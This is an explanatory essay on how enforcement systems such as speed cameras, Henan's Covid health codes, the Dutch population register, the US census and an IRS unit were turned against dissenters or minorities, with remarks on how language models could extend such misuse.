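# How systems built to enforce rules are turned against dissent, and what AI changes

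## What does it mean to turn an enforcement system against dissent?

An enforcement system consists of the people, rules, data and machines used to detect when a rule is broken, identify who broke it and impose a penalty. Tax audits, parking fines, border checks and public health passes all depend on one. Most people find these systems a nuisance but put up with them because they want other people to follow the rules too.

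A government turns an enforcement system against dissent when it uses the system to penalise, track or restrict people because they oppose it. Dissent means protest, criticism or political organising against those in power, whether or not the law permits it. The penalty can look unrelated to politics, such as a traffic fine or, as in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, a red Covid code on the phone of a bank depositor who planned to join a protest.

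### From photograph to fine

An enforcement system has six linked steps: rule, detection, identification, decision, penalty and appeal. Speed camera enforcement in Britain is a good example because it includes all six and few people suspect it of being political.

With a speed camera, the rule is the speed limit, and the roadside camera detects a speeding car by photographing it. According to the AA, a British motoring organisation, the camera also records the date and time, the car's speed and the limit on that road. The number plate is then used to find the address that the national vehicle licensing agency holds for the car.

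People do much of the work between the photograph and the letter. Under Kent Police's procedure, staff view every offence, check the recorded speed against a second measurement and judge whether the evidence is likely to hold up. They cancel weak cases and give each cancellation a reason code, and a manager checks a sample of them. An automatic search of police records finds the registered keeper only after this review, so staff in Kent make part of the decision before the keeper is identified.

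A number plate identifies a car but not its driver, so the law requires the car's keeper to say who was driving. According to the government's guidance, *Speeding penalties*, the keeper receives a notice of intended prosecution within 14 days, along with a form asking for the driver's name. The keeper has 28 days to reply, and ignoring the form can lead to court. The driver then gets either a fixed penalty or a summons. The minimum penalty is £100 and three points on the licence, though police offer some drivers a speed awareness course instead. A driver who gets twelve points within three years can lose their licence.

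A driver who disputes the notice can plead not guilty and go to court. The court can fine a driver it finds guilty up to £1,000, or £2,500 for a motorway offence, so contesting the notice risks a larger fine.

Different organisations can control different links in the enforcement chain. National Highways, the government company that runs England's main roads, supplies the cameras, but only the police decide whether to prosecute, according to the guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. In the Australian state of Victoria, the decision link involves more checks. The Victorian Government's *Speed verification* describes fixed cameras that measure each speed twice with independent units. Two qualified officers must separately agree that an offence took place, and Victoria Police must then be satisfied before a fine goes out.

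None of this human work is technically necessary. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, 2015) divided enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and showed that a red-light camera system can automate all three. The camera triggers when a car crosses on red, a computer looks up the owner's address, and a machine prints and posts the ticket. They thought some inefficiency was worth keeping. Their three stages are less detailed than the six links, which usefully separate finding a person from judging one.

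### Built for repression, redirected or mistaken

Repurposing an enforcement system means using it for an aim other than the one its makers intended or a legislature approved. This is possible because many enforcement tools are dual use. In its older sense, "dual use" describes technology with both military and civilian applications. More broadly, it covers any tool that can serve both an accepted purpose and a harmful one, such as a camera that reads number plates.

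Some systems used to punish critics were built for that purpose, not repurposed for it later. When secret police use an index of government opponents to punish dissent, for example, they are using it as its designers intended.

An enforcement system that is turned against dissent was first used for something else, and usually still is. Suppose police set motorway cameras to flag the number plates of people who attended an opposition rally, and then pull those cars over. The cameras still catch speeders, and their maintenance contract, legal basis and most of their daily output stay the same.

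Finally, a fair system can punish people by mistake, as the British cameras did. On some roads the speed limit varies, and overhead signs display the current one. Because of a slight delay between the signs and the cameras, some drivers had no time to slow down or were held to a limit that had already changed. Ministers learned of the fault after a driver challenged a speeding offence on the M5 motorway. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a ministerial statement to Parliament in December 2025, Lightwood reported about 2,650 false activations since 2021 out of roughly 6 million, or about one in 2,300. Each was a false positive, a case where a system flags someone who lacks the trait it looks for.

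The authorities were slow to respond, but the eventual remedy was generous. The government promised refunds and the removal of points. Police chiefs told the affected forces to drop all cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them, which cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses. In November 2026 the Home Office revoked its approval of the camera model. Jervis (2026) reported the shutdown in *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*. An independent review found that National Highways and others had missed ten chances to deal with the problem after it was first reported in January 2025. Ames (2026) quotes the review at length in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*.

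The drivers in that affair had nothing in common except being on the same road at the same time. Nobody gained from fining them, and once the scale was clear, no official had a reason to defend the fines. Redirected systems lack that pressure for correction because the people who control them want the result. They are also harder to spot than systems built for repression, which need their own budget and staff and have a visible purpose from the start. And they are harder to switch off because their original purpose remains real, so a citizen who objects to the rally list has to explain who will catch the speeders instead. Redirected systems need separate study for these reasons.

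It is not always easy to distinguish turning an enforcement system against dissent from honest error. An agency may be slow to correct mistakes because it is badly run or because it does not mind who suffers from them, and outsiders can be unable to tell which for a long time.

### Function creep

An enforcement system can be repurposed suddenly, by order, or gradually, which scholars of technology call function creep. In everyday use, the phrase means that a system expands beyond its original purposes. Hundreds of publications a year use it as a criticism, but in *The concept of function creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found none that had analysed the idea itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

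In this definition, a system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what its hardware could do. A change is transformative if it makes the system a different kind of thing, rather than having it do more of the same. It is imperceptible if people don't recognise it as a transformation while it is happening. That also makes it contestable, because a change this large called for a debate and did not get one.

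Innovation also gives systems new functions, but for Koops function creep differs because the change goes unacknowledged. It causes concern both because of the change itself and because nobody has treated the change as one that needs discussing. People who call a development "function creep" are therefore arguing that it has changed direction, even though it looks like a series of small steps along the same path.

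Road cameras could be turned against dissent gradually. Nott's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes Heads-Up, a commercial system from Acusensus that detects mobile phone use and unworn seat belts as well as speeding. A town that announces such cameras and votes on them has extended its road safety enforcement, whether or not one likes it. Suppose the police later use the cameras to look for stolen cars, then the cars of wanted suspects, then those of "persons of interest", then those of people who organise demonstrations. Each addition resembles the one before, but by the end the cameras record political association, which has nothing to do with driving.

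Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) traces how Swedish surveillance law expanded over several decades. A law of the early 1970s allowed preventive phone tapping, under a court order, of suspected members of foreign terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the powers to Swedish citizens but decided against it. In 2007 the government widened preventive surveillance to counter terrorism and certain other crimes against national security, citing the old law as precedent. A 2012 law then gave agencies access to stored communications data, including the past locations of phones. It required no particular level of suspicion, only that the information could be of particular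 importance in preventing or detecting fairly serious crimes, and the agencies approved their own requests until 2019.

Naarttijärvi distinguishes this widening from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, where a power keeps its purpose but its protections weaken. The 2007 law at first required particular reasons to assume that a specific individual would commit a serious crime. From 2015, a looser standard applied to anyone who belonged to or acted for an organisation that posed a significant risk. These laws concerned terrorism and other serious crime, not protest. Still, a rule based on membership is easier to extend to political groups than one that requires evidence about a person's own plans.

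*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, raises a serious objection to the whole idea of "creep", arguing that the term treats the normal condition of software as an exception. Makers of face recognition and similar systems build them to be repurposed; a system that controls entry to company grounds can go on to log attendance and then to check for face masks. On this view, the term gives designers too much credit by implying that they had control in the first place. Kornweitz is also doubtful about purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. European data protection law contains that rule, but police and intelligence agencies can often override it in the name of national security.

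This seems right about the software but is less convincing about institutions. Whether a police force may search a company's attendance log depends on laws, contracts and people who can refuse, and these vary greatly even between places that use the same software. Repurposing is also not bad in itself. Kornweitz gives the example of researchers who used a medical risk-scoring algorithm in a way its makers had not planned, and so discovered that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

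Koops's concept has a different gap for the study of dissent. It concerns what a data system does, but a government can punish critics without changing that. For example, officials could leave every camera working as before and drop the cases of everyone except known activists. This is selective enforcement, which means enforcing a commonly broken rule only against chosen people. The redirection happens entirely in the decision link, so an inspection of the technology would not find it.

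### Facial recognition, target lists and language models

Facial recognition software matches a face in an image to a face in a database. It converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are, and an operator sets how close they must be to count as a match. A loose setting produces more false matches, while a strict one misses more of the people sought. A speed camera's photograph of a number plate leads to the vehicle's registered keeper, who must then name the driver, whereas a correct face match identifies a person directly, without anyone's cooperation.

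A target list is the list of people or things that operators set a system to look for or act on. It may contain number plates, faces, phone numbers or words in social media posts. Police can replace every entry without changing the cameras or software, so they may use the same equipment to look for car thieves one day and march organisers the next.

A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read, write and classify. When connected to tools such as databases or email, it can also carry out tasks that take many steps. An official could have one find which of a hundred thousand posts criticise the governor, look up the writers and draft the notices. Language models can work at several links in the enforcement chain, including the decision, which Kent and Victoria leave to trained staff.

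### Law enforcement or political punishment?

Governments that use these systems on protesters usually call it law enforcement, and sometimes that is all it is, because some protesters break valid laws. Smashing a shop window is the same offence during a march as after a football match, and police can reasonably use the same cameras to find whoever did it.

The closest official attempt to define when enforcement is turned against dissent is the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *The definition of political prisoner* (2012), a resolution by parliamentarians from the member states of Europe's main human rights organisation. It considers a detainee a political prisoner if any one of five conditions is met. The detention may violate a basic right such as free expression or assembly, or be purely political and unconnected to any offence. It may, for political motives, be clearly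 out of proportion to the offence or discriminate against the detainee relative to others. Or it may result from clearly unfair proceedings that appear connected with the authorities' political motives. The conditions on proportion and discrimination matter most for enforcement systems, because they can apply to someone who is guilty. The resolution excludes people whom a state has prosecuted and sentenced for terrorist crimes in line with its own law and the European Convention on Human Rights, so part of the dispute becomes who counts as a terrorist.

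According to the European Stability Initiative's *Showdown in Strasbourg*, some members tried to stop the vote by arguing that the Assembly had no right to define the term. The resolution passed by 100 votes to 64. Freedom House (2012), an American democracy organisation, called it the first such set of criteria from a major intergovernmental body.

The resolution covers only detention, while most enforcement systems fine people, block them or flag them. A broader test is whether the authorities would have penalised the person for the same act without its political content. If police fine marchers for blocking a main road for an hour, the fine is ordinary law enforcement if they would also have fined a wedding convoy for doing so. It is political if they would have let the convoy through, even though the marchers broke the law. The same comparison applies to severity, such as when police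 fine both groups but fine one ten times as much.

The test works less well in some cases. If a law forbids insulting the president, the political content is the offence, so every conviction counts as political punishment, no matter how scrupulously the courts proceed. Other acts have no obvious non-political equivalent, and people will disagree about what to compare them with. The most common difficulty is getting evidence of who else broke the rule and went unpunished. That requires records such as Kent's reason codes for cancelled cases, in a form that outsiders can examine.

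An enforcement system can be turned against dissent before it penalises anyone. Police who add a person to a target list for organising a lawful march have singled out that person for their politics, even if no fine follows. Unlike a speeding driver, who gets a letter within two weeks and can contest it, a person on such a list may never be notified and so has nothing to appeal.

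## How is an existing system redirected?

Sometimes a target list comes to light. In June 2022, bank depositors arriving in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, learned they were on one when they scanned a code at the railway station and their phones showed red. Few cases of redirection are as well documented. The depositors talked to reporters and compared experiences online, and within two weeks the local Communist Party disciplinary body confirmed that officials had tampered with their codes.

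### The red codes in Zhengzhou

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan closed their online services, telling customers they were upgrading their systems. *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance* (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022) cites local media reports that a police investigation into shareholders of the parent bank had made 40 billion yuan (about $6 billion) inaccessible. In late May, hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou and protested outside the banking regulator, without result. They planned another protest for 13 June.

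Anyone travelling in China at the time needed a green health code on their phone. The health code was an enforcement system with all six links. Its rule was that infected people and their close contacts had to stay away from everyone else. It detected them through test results, phone location data and the QR codes people scanned at stations and shops. It identified users by their national identity number, and software decided whether each person was green, yellow or red. The penalty for red was a ban from public transport and public venues, usually with two weeks of quarantine. People could appeal by calling a hotline or producing a series of negative tests.

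Local governments could change the rules that produced the colours and enter their own data, the Oxford political scientist Thornton writes in *Grid Meets Web*. This feature mattered most in Henan, where two officials in Zhengzhou's epidemic command centre used it. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, they were the head and deputy head of the centre's social governance department, and the head was also a senior figure in the Party commission that oversees the city's police and courts. They gave the job of turning depositors' codes red to an official responsible for social stability, another who managed health codes, and the deputy manager of a local data company. These three arranged for a depositor's code to turn red when the depositor scanned a venue code in Henan.

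In *China's bank run victims planned to protest*, Gan describes what happened to Liu, a tech worker from Beijing. Liu arrived in Zhengzhou that Sunday with a negative test, a hotel booking and a green code, which turned red at the station exit. Police escorted him to a quarantine hotel, where about 40 depositors had gathered by evening, and put him on a train home the next afternoon. His code was still red, which should have kept him out of the station, so they let him travel without scanning anything. Officials probably would not have sent him across the country by train if they had thought he was infectious. A factory owner told the South China Morning Post, in *Fears of data abuse as Chinese health code turns red*, that police took him to a university library, where staff from the banking regulator tried to persuade him and other depositors to go home.

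The clearest evidence came from Qiu, a teacher in Jiangsu province. A fellow depositor had shared a photograph of a Zhengzhou QR code to find out whether people outside Henan were also affected. Qiu scanned it at home, and his health code turned red. When he scanned it with his wife's phone, her code stayed green. The place and the QR code were the same, so the result must have depended on whose phone scanned it.

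The disciplinary body reported on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors (Global Times, *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, 2022). Of these, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them. The disciplinary body called the officials' actions a typical abuse of power. The head of the department lost his posts, his deputy was demoted, and the three who carried out the order received demerits.

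The admission is strong evidence of what happened, since the Party had nothing to gain by inventing it, but weaker evidence of who was behind it. According to the findings, two mid-level officials acted without authorisation. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* notes that the findings did not explain how those officials had obtained the banks' customer details. One depositor said that the codes of four relatives in her registered household had also turned red, which suggests that someone had matched the bank list against household records.

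Two days after the findings, a deputy director at the National Health Commission said that changing codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic was "strictly prohibited", according to China Daily's *Abuse of epidemic controls criticized*. Two weeks later, some depositors' codes turned red again. Feng (2022), in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, reported that about ten depositors in other provinces had seen a message that Henan rated their health risk as high. One woman in Shandong called the Zhengzhou hotline and her code turned green within minutes, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Around 400 depositors had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day.

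The city's data bureau blamed technical issues during an upgrade, and the provincial health commission blamed a "switch of systems", as Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* (2022) reported. Neither explains why the fault affected people who banked at the same few banks, although reporters talked mainly to depositors and might have missed other victims. The June list may still have been in the system, and the upgrade may have reactivated it. If so, the officials were telling the truth about July, and the episode shows how hard it is to remove a target list completely.

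### Changing the records, the rule or the choice of offender

Operators stopped the depositors without building anything new. They changed the decision link by making the system treat healthy people as infectious. Anyone who can edit the records can make a false entry, and their superiors can order them to. The system works as before for everyone else, so only the victims are likely to notice, and they may struggle to prove the entry is false.

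Yang Jiahao, a former wealth manager in Guangzhou, had that difficulty in September 2022. Burke and colleagues report that he had bought a ticket to Beijing to lodge complaints with the central government. The night before the trip, he had dinner with a woman he described as a handler, someone whom state security hires to keep potential troublemakers in check. The next morning, health authorities reported a Covid case less than a kilometre from the restaurant. City rules called for a yellow code, but his turned red, and he had to quarantine at home. Yang may well be right that this was deliberate, but with a real case nearby, an overcautious official or a badly set threshold could have produced the same result. He could not compare his case with hundreds of others in group chats, as the Zhengzhou depositors could.

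Officials can also write a new rule without changing the machinery or the records. Legislators can do this openly, as in Hungary, where parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. During a wave of protests, Georgia's parliament sharply raised the fines for blocking roads. A published law is easy to see, but it makes the redirection legal, and the police officer who enforces it can truthfully say that the law requires it.

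Rules inside software are much harder to see. Thornton describes how engineers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, modified the Suzhou health code at the request of local officials who wanted to track "key populations". Officials could mark the city's 8 million migrant workers as provisionally safe and easily revoke that status. Suzhou also announced a more ambitious change. In September 2020 it piloted an extension to its health app that would score residents on matters such as traffic behaviour and volunteering, and give high scorers priority access to public services. The city ended the trial three days later, after fierce criticism online.

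A government can selectively enforce an old rule without a new law or new software. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu argue that authoritarian governments charge opponents with non-political crimes, even when they could prosecute them for their activism, because an ordinary charge damages an opponent's moral standing and reduces the risk of a backlash. SCCEI's *China Has Laws Banning Political Activism. Why Charge Critics with Non-Political Crimes?*, a Stanford research brief on the study, gives the example of Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon and critic of the Party who was charged with embezzlement.

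In a survey experiment with more than 1,000 respondents, Pan and colleagues found that charging a hypothetical critic with a non-political crime made people think worse of the critic's morals, less willing to dissent on the critic's behalf, and more supportive of repression. These results may not carry over to a famous critic, whose supporters already suspect the motive. Still, the experiment suggests why the authorities might prefer non-political charges even when they could bring openly political ones. This route is also the hardest to detect from a single case, because the accused may be guilty.

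### Reusing data and joining databases

In December 2020 someone shot dead the biker gang boss Nick Martin at a speedway in Perth, Australia. Racegoers had checked in with their phones so that health officials could contact them after an outbreak. Police obtained the names, phone numbers and arrival times of 2,439 of them, although the state premier had promised on Facebook that only contact tracers would have access to the data. According to Burke and colleagues, police eventually solved the murder with footprints, phone tracking and a confession.

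This reuse changed the detection and identification links, because a public health record became a list of people present at a crime scene. The agency that holds the data can share it voluntarily, or police can use their legal powers to demand it. The people in the records usually learn of this later, if at all. Few police purposes are easier to support than solving a murder, but the same kind of record would show who attended a political meeting. Police in Queensland and Victoria also sought check-in data for investigations, and lawmakers in both states later tightened the rules on access. In Israel, the government used the Shin Bet security agency's phone-tracking technology for contact tracing, and in 2021 the agency used it to send threatening texts to people it suspected of taking part in clashes in Jerusalem.

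Linking databases lets one authority's decision take effect in places it does not govern. Yuan, a depositor in Shenzhen, had not recently left the city when his health code turned red. According to the South China Morning Post, his local government said Henan had issued the red code and a national platform had passed it on. He could not use public transport or enter public places in Shenzhen until Henan turned the code green. But a depositor in Shanghai who was marked high-risk in the Henan system kept his green Shanghai code, and nobody contacted him.

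Poor connections between systems probably protected him. Thornton describes a patchwork of health codes so incompatible that residents spoke of "one person, six codes". A data official in Hangzhou said that local departments were reluctant to give up data because it gave them power. But some systems were linked to the police from the start. A 2020 *New York Times* analysis, cited by Thornton, found that the Hangzhou app sent users' locations to a server under police control. Burke and colleagues report that in February 2022, police in Heilongjiang province sought an upgrade that would let them search the Covid test results of anyone in China in real time.

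*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Russia and China. It found that centralising administrative data and using it for law enforcement and political punishment was one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices, in democracies as well as autocracies. But keeping systems fragmented caused problems too, because it spread responsibility among so many organisations that none had to answer for the result. The study selected surveillance, predictive policing and information control systems with enough public documentation, so the comparison helps explain how misuse works but cannot show how common it is.

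### When someone else takes control

Someone new can also take control of a system without altering it. This may be a successor, such as a new government or an invader, as when German occupiers took over the Dutch population register in 1940. It may also be an intruder, such as the unknown people who secretly used the wiretapping functions of a Greek mobile network to listen to officials in Athens. A successor takes over every link at once, usually openly, while an intruder may control only one and depends on staying hidden.

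The health codes created this risk as well. Thornton notes that in August 2022 a hacker offered to sell, for $4,000, what they said were the personal details of 48.5 million people from Shanghai's health code database. Deleting the data protects people from such a buyer if nobody has kept a copy, but the original operator's promises do not. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi destroyed a billion pieces of pandemic data while an outside auditor and a notary watched, but few other places followed. Guangdong had already introduced a residence code linking people's identity numbers and addresses. Thornton warns that this code would make it easy for officials to keep chosen groups out of public places, though she does not report that they have done so.

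### More reach for the same purpose

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from safeguard rollbacks and altered affordances, both of which can make a power more intrusive without changing its stated purpose.

When a technology improves but the law stays the same, the technology's affordances (what it allows its user to do) change, and the same legal power reveals more. In the 1960s, a person's phone records showed the numbers called from a landline. Today the equivalent records can show where a mobile phone has been minute by minute, which may include a union office or an opposition leader's home. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish legislators nevertheless reused their old privacy analysis almost word for word, treating such records as much less sensitive than the content of calls. They did so until judgments from the European Union's top court forced a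 change.

Another article on Verfassungsblog (2021) shows how quickly this can happen. Swedish law defines the channels that the country's signals intelligence agency may tap as fibre-optic cores, which are the individual strands inside a cable. Experts who reviewed the matter in 2009 calculated that a single core could carry the communications of 200,000 internet users, and they expected that figure to reach 1.6 million by 2011. Routine work by network engineers would then expose eight times as many people through one core, without a new vote in parliament.

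An agency can also add a capability on purpose. Moscow's authorities connected metro cameras to facial recognition, and police used it to stop people on their way to protests. In Hyderabad, India, police enforcing a mask rule carried tablets that could also compare faces with a database of offenders. Such a purchase leaves a contract and a budget line that outsiders can find, whereas nobody has to approve gradual improvements to a phone network. Either way, the detection and identification links become stronger, even if the rule stays the same.

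Safeguard rollbacks often change the decision or appeal link. When Sweden let its signals intelligence agency tap cables in 2008, public anger led the government to bar the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. In 2013 the Security Service and a national police department gained that power, on condition that they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation. The government later argued that this was impractical because, if intelligence about a planned terrorist attack led police to open an investigation, the agency would have to stop reporting to them when they most needed it. In 2019 the condition was replaced by a rule against using the intelligence in criminal investigations.

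Each of these steps had a reasonable argument behind it, which is partly why rollbacks succeed. Rollbacks are public, since legislators have to pass them, but they are also technical and dull, and Naarttijärvi thinks they therefore attract less attention than new powers. The Swedish case also looks like function creep, because it let police direct an operation originally meant for defence intelligence.

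### What a ban on new purposes misses

Purpose limitation forbids only one of Naarttijärvi's three kinds of expansion, function creep, because it compares only the stated purpose with the actual use. Suppose a law lets police obtain phone records to investigate serious crime. If they use the records to find the organisers of a lawful march, the purpose has changed and the rule forbids it. But suppose phones begin to record every journey, which tells police far more about people's politics, and parliament then drops the requirement for a court order. Police are still investigating serious crime, so the rule forbids neither change, even though the power has become much more useful against dissent.

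Even there it has limits. A legislature can authorise a new purpose, and a prosecutor who singles out a critic for embezzlement can say that the purpose is to punish embezzlement. In Henan the ban clearly applied but did not stop the officials, though it gave the disciplinary body a rule to punish them under.

According to Naarttijärvi, the main limit on governments so far has come from European courts, which review whether surveillance is proportionate but tend to demand safeguards instead of forbidding it. *How to design a surveillance barometer* describes a broader proposal by the German scholar Alexander Roßnagel for a "general surveillance calculus", which would review all existing surveillance powers together. The proposal builds on a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that keeping everyone's telecommunications records leaves less room for other data collection without specific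 grounds. Reviewers could then take into account that phone records had become more revealing, even if nobody had changed their purpose.

| Route | Link that changes | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries | Decision | Anyone able to edit records, or their superior | Red codes in Zhengzhou |
| New rule, same machine | Rule or penalty | Legislators, or officials who set software rules | Hungary's Pride ban |
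| Selective use of an old rule | Decision | Police, prosecutors, inspectors | Ren Zhiqiang's embezzlement charge |
| Old data, new use | Detection and identification | The agency holding the data, or police with legal powers | Speedway check-ins in Perth |
| Joined databases | Identification and penalty | Agencies that share data | Henan's red code in Shenzhen |
| Weaker safeguards | Decision or appeal | Legislators | Swedish police and cable tapping |
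| New capability | Detection and identification | Agencies, suppliers, network engineers | Face matching in Moscow's metro |
| New controller | Any or all | A new government, an occupier, an intruder | Dutch population register |

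## What does the record before AI show?

Governments repurposed records and wiretaps long before anyone could automate the work, and there is good evidence of how they did it in five cases. In two of these, officials singled out Dutch Jews and Japanese Americans for their ancestry, not for dissent. Those two cases are included because officials used ordinary records to find people, and the same method works against protesters.

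### The Dutch population register

Dutch officials finished one of Europe's most thorough population registers shortly before Germany invaded in May 1940. Every resident had a personal card listing their name, address, family, occupation and religion, and the town hall updated it when they moved, married or had a child. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, who had led both the national statistics bureau and the registration office, wrote that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify the work of town halls and help social research. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), by statistician William Seltzer and historian Margo Anderson, quotes his remark and lists ten cases in which officials misused population data or tried to expand it when misuse was very likely.

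Methorst and his colleague J. L. Lentz wanted more than convenience. In a 1936 line quoted by the media scholar Liam Cole Young, they imagined data so complete that it formed "a paper human who represents the natural human". According to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, Methorst also hoped to use statistics to plan and "improve" the population, a respectable idea at the time.

Lentz ran the registration office under the occupation. By early 1941 he had used the general register to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti. He designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and Jews' cards carried a large J. Police could stop anyone in the street, read the card and check it against the register. The occupiers deported about 107,000 Jews, and about 5,000 of them came back.

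On 27 March 1943 a resistance group led by the artists Willem Arondeus and Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam registry dressed as policemen, sedated the guards and set off explosives among the card cabinets. Sympathetic firefighters deliberately delayed, then soaked what was left. The attack destroyed only about 15 per cent of the cards, and the Germans had already deported roughly half of the people they would deport in total. They executed twelve men for the attack. Officials in The Hague still used central identity card records to expose forgeries until British aircraft bombed the building that held them in April 1944, killing about 60 people. Neither attack stopped the deportations, which ended in September 1944, when few registered Jews remained and Allied armies were close. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the register.

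Historians disagree about how much the register contributed to the high death rate among Dutch Jews, which was 73 per cent, against 40 per cent for Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, according to Seltzer and Anderson. Seltzer and Anderson note that the German commissioner for administration and justice stressed the register's importance in September 1941, as the British historian Bob Moore did much later. Their best evidence is that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere who were living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, even though they had few local friends. They think this is because many of the refugees avoided registering.

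That comparison is suggestive, but the refugees had already fled the Nazis once, and people who distrusted the registration office were probably also quicker to hide. The high death rate also has other possible explanations. Committed Nazis ran a civilian administration in the Netherlands, while the German army governed Belgium. Dutch police and officials cooperated extensively, the country had few remote places to hide, and large hiding networks formed only after many of the trains had left. Survival also varied widely between Dutch provinces that all used the same registration system, so something else must explain those differences. The register probably made the deportations faster and more complete, but nobody can say with confidence how many people would have lived without it.

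### Census counts and the internment of Japanese Americans

The United States takes a census to share out seats in Congress and to describe its population. The 1940 census recorded everyone's race, and the law required individual answers to be kept confidential.

Seltzer and Anderson reconstructed what the Census Bureau did after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Within two days the bureau published the first of several special counts of people of Japanese ancestry. In January it gave the army on the West Coast figures for individual census tracts, small districts within a city or county. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the removal. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The government detained about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

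None of this required names. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish microdata, which identify individuals, from what they call mesodata, counts for areas small enough that officials can use them to plan operations on the ground. With block counts, the army could work out where to post its orders and how many people each assembly centre had to hold. The orders required families to come forward and register. A confidentiality law that protects only names therefore leaves unprotected much of the information a government needs to round up a group that lives close together. Seltzer and Anderson report general agreement that the bureau broke the spirit of its promise, if not the letter.

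For decades the bureau also denied that it had handed over any names. From the 1960 census onwards, it advertised a story that it had refused to give Japanese Americans' names to the War Department in 1942. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission on the internment, Okamura called the refusal "alleged" and complained that the bureau had made it a major selling point. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that the bureau had released names, but by 2007 they had found such evidence in the archives.

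A clause in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 set aside the confidentiality rules and let the Commerce Secretary release individual records, according to Anderson and Seltzer's history of the law. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that their research showed the Census Bureau had helped lobby Congress for the act. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, citing threats to President Roosevelt. Juichi Uyemoto, the man whose remark had caused the alarm, was already in a mental hospital with schizophrenia. The Treasury Secretary requested the list anyway, and the bureau supplied it.

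Seltzer thought the request had gone through too smoothly to be the first. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, he and Anderson also found references to five later requests from the FBI and other agencies, none about Japanese Americans. Congress had made the exception to census confidentiality for the war, but it had become useful to police with other concerns. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947.

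The researchers concluded that the bureau had broken no law by releasing the names, according to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked. The university also cited press reports from 2004 that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of people of Arab ancestry by postal code, which were mesodata too.

### Tax files and FBI lists

In 1975 and 1976, a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated how intelligence agencies and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, had treated American citizens. At the hearing recorded in the committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), Church said that a tax return can reveal a person's employer, children, illnesses and gifts to a church. The IRS can also demand financial records without first showing that anyone has probably committed a crime.

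The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) traces how the IRS came to use these powers on activists. In June 1969, a Senate subcommittee berated an IRS official, Leon Green, for doing too little about activist organisations. President Nixon was also worried at the time that tax-exempt money was helping to pay for riots on campuses and in cities. Immediately after his hearing, Green recommended a new unit, which became the Special Service Staff. IRS officials kept its existence from colleagues who had no "need to know".

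Normally, IRS district offices chose whom to investigate by looking at where people had underpaid before. The Special Service Staff took most of its names from agencies that had no interest in tax. The FBI sent it reports on "dissident or extremist" groups and a list of 2,300 organisations under the headings Old Left, New Left and Right Wing. The Justice Department sent printouts of 10,000 to 16,000 names. Some belonged to prominent citizens whom the department thought could help calm a riot, but the unit's staff did not know this and opened files on them too.

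By the end, the unit had targeted about 8,000 people and 3,000 groups. The groups included the American Library Association, the Conservative Book Club, the University of North Carolina and about fifty branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation.

Green and his superior had tried to build in a safeguard by letting the unit pass information to the districts but not order audits. They expected local staff to throw out weak cases, but the staff rarely did. One auditor examined a civil liberties library in California although he thought the information from Washington, much of it about old Communist connections, did not justify an audit. He found nothing that threatened the library's tax exemption. A revenue officer in Los Angeles pursued a man for missing returns and discovered that the government would have owed the man a refund. Another officer checked a woman who merely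 shared a name with an activist's wife. Collection staff told the investigators that they did not normally question such requests.

The unit checked about half the names on its list and referred 225 cases to the districts. By 1975 these had led to a little over $600,000 in tax assessments, most of it from four cases. Activists had not turned out to be a serious tax problem. Donald Alexander abolished the unit in 1973, soon after he became IRS commissioner and learned what it was doing. He later found that a separate IRS intelligence database held 465,442 names, including his own.

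A Democratic administration did this too. In 1961 President Kennedy said at a news conference that he was sure the tax authorities were looking into the funding of right-wing extremists. The next day an IRS official asked for a list of organisations to examine. His colleagues produced 18 names, partly by reading *Newsweek* and *Time*.

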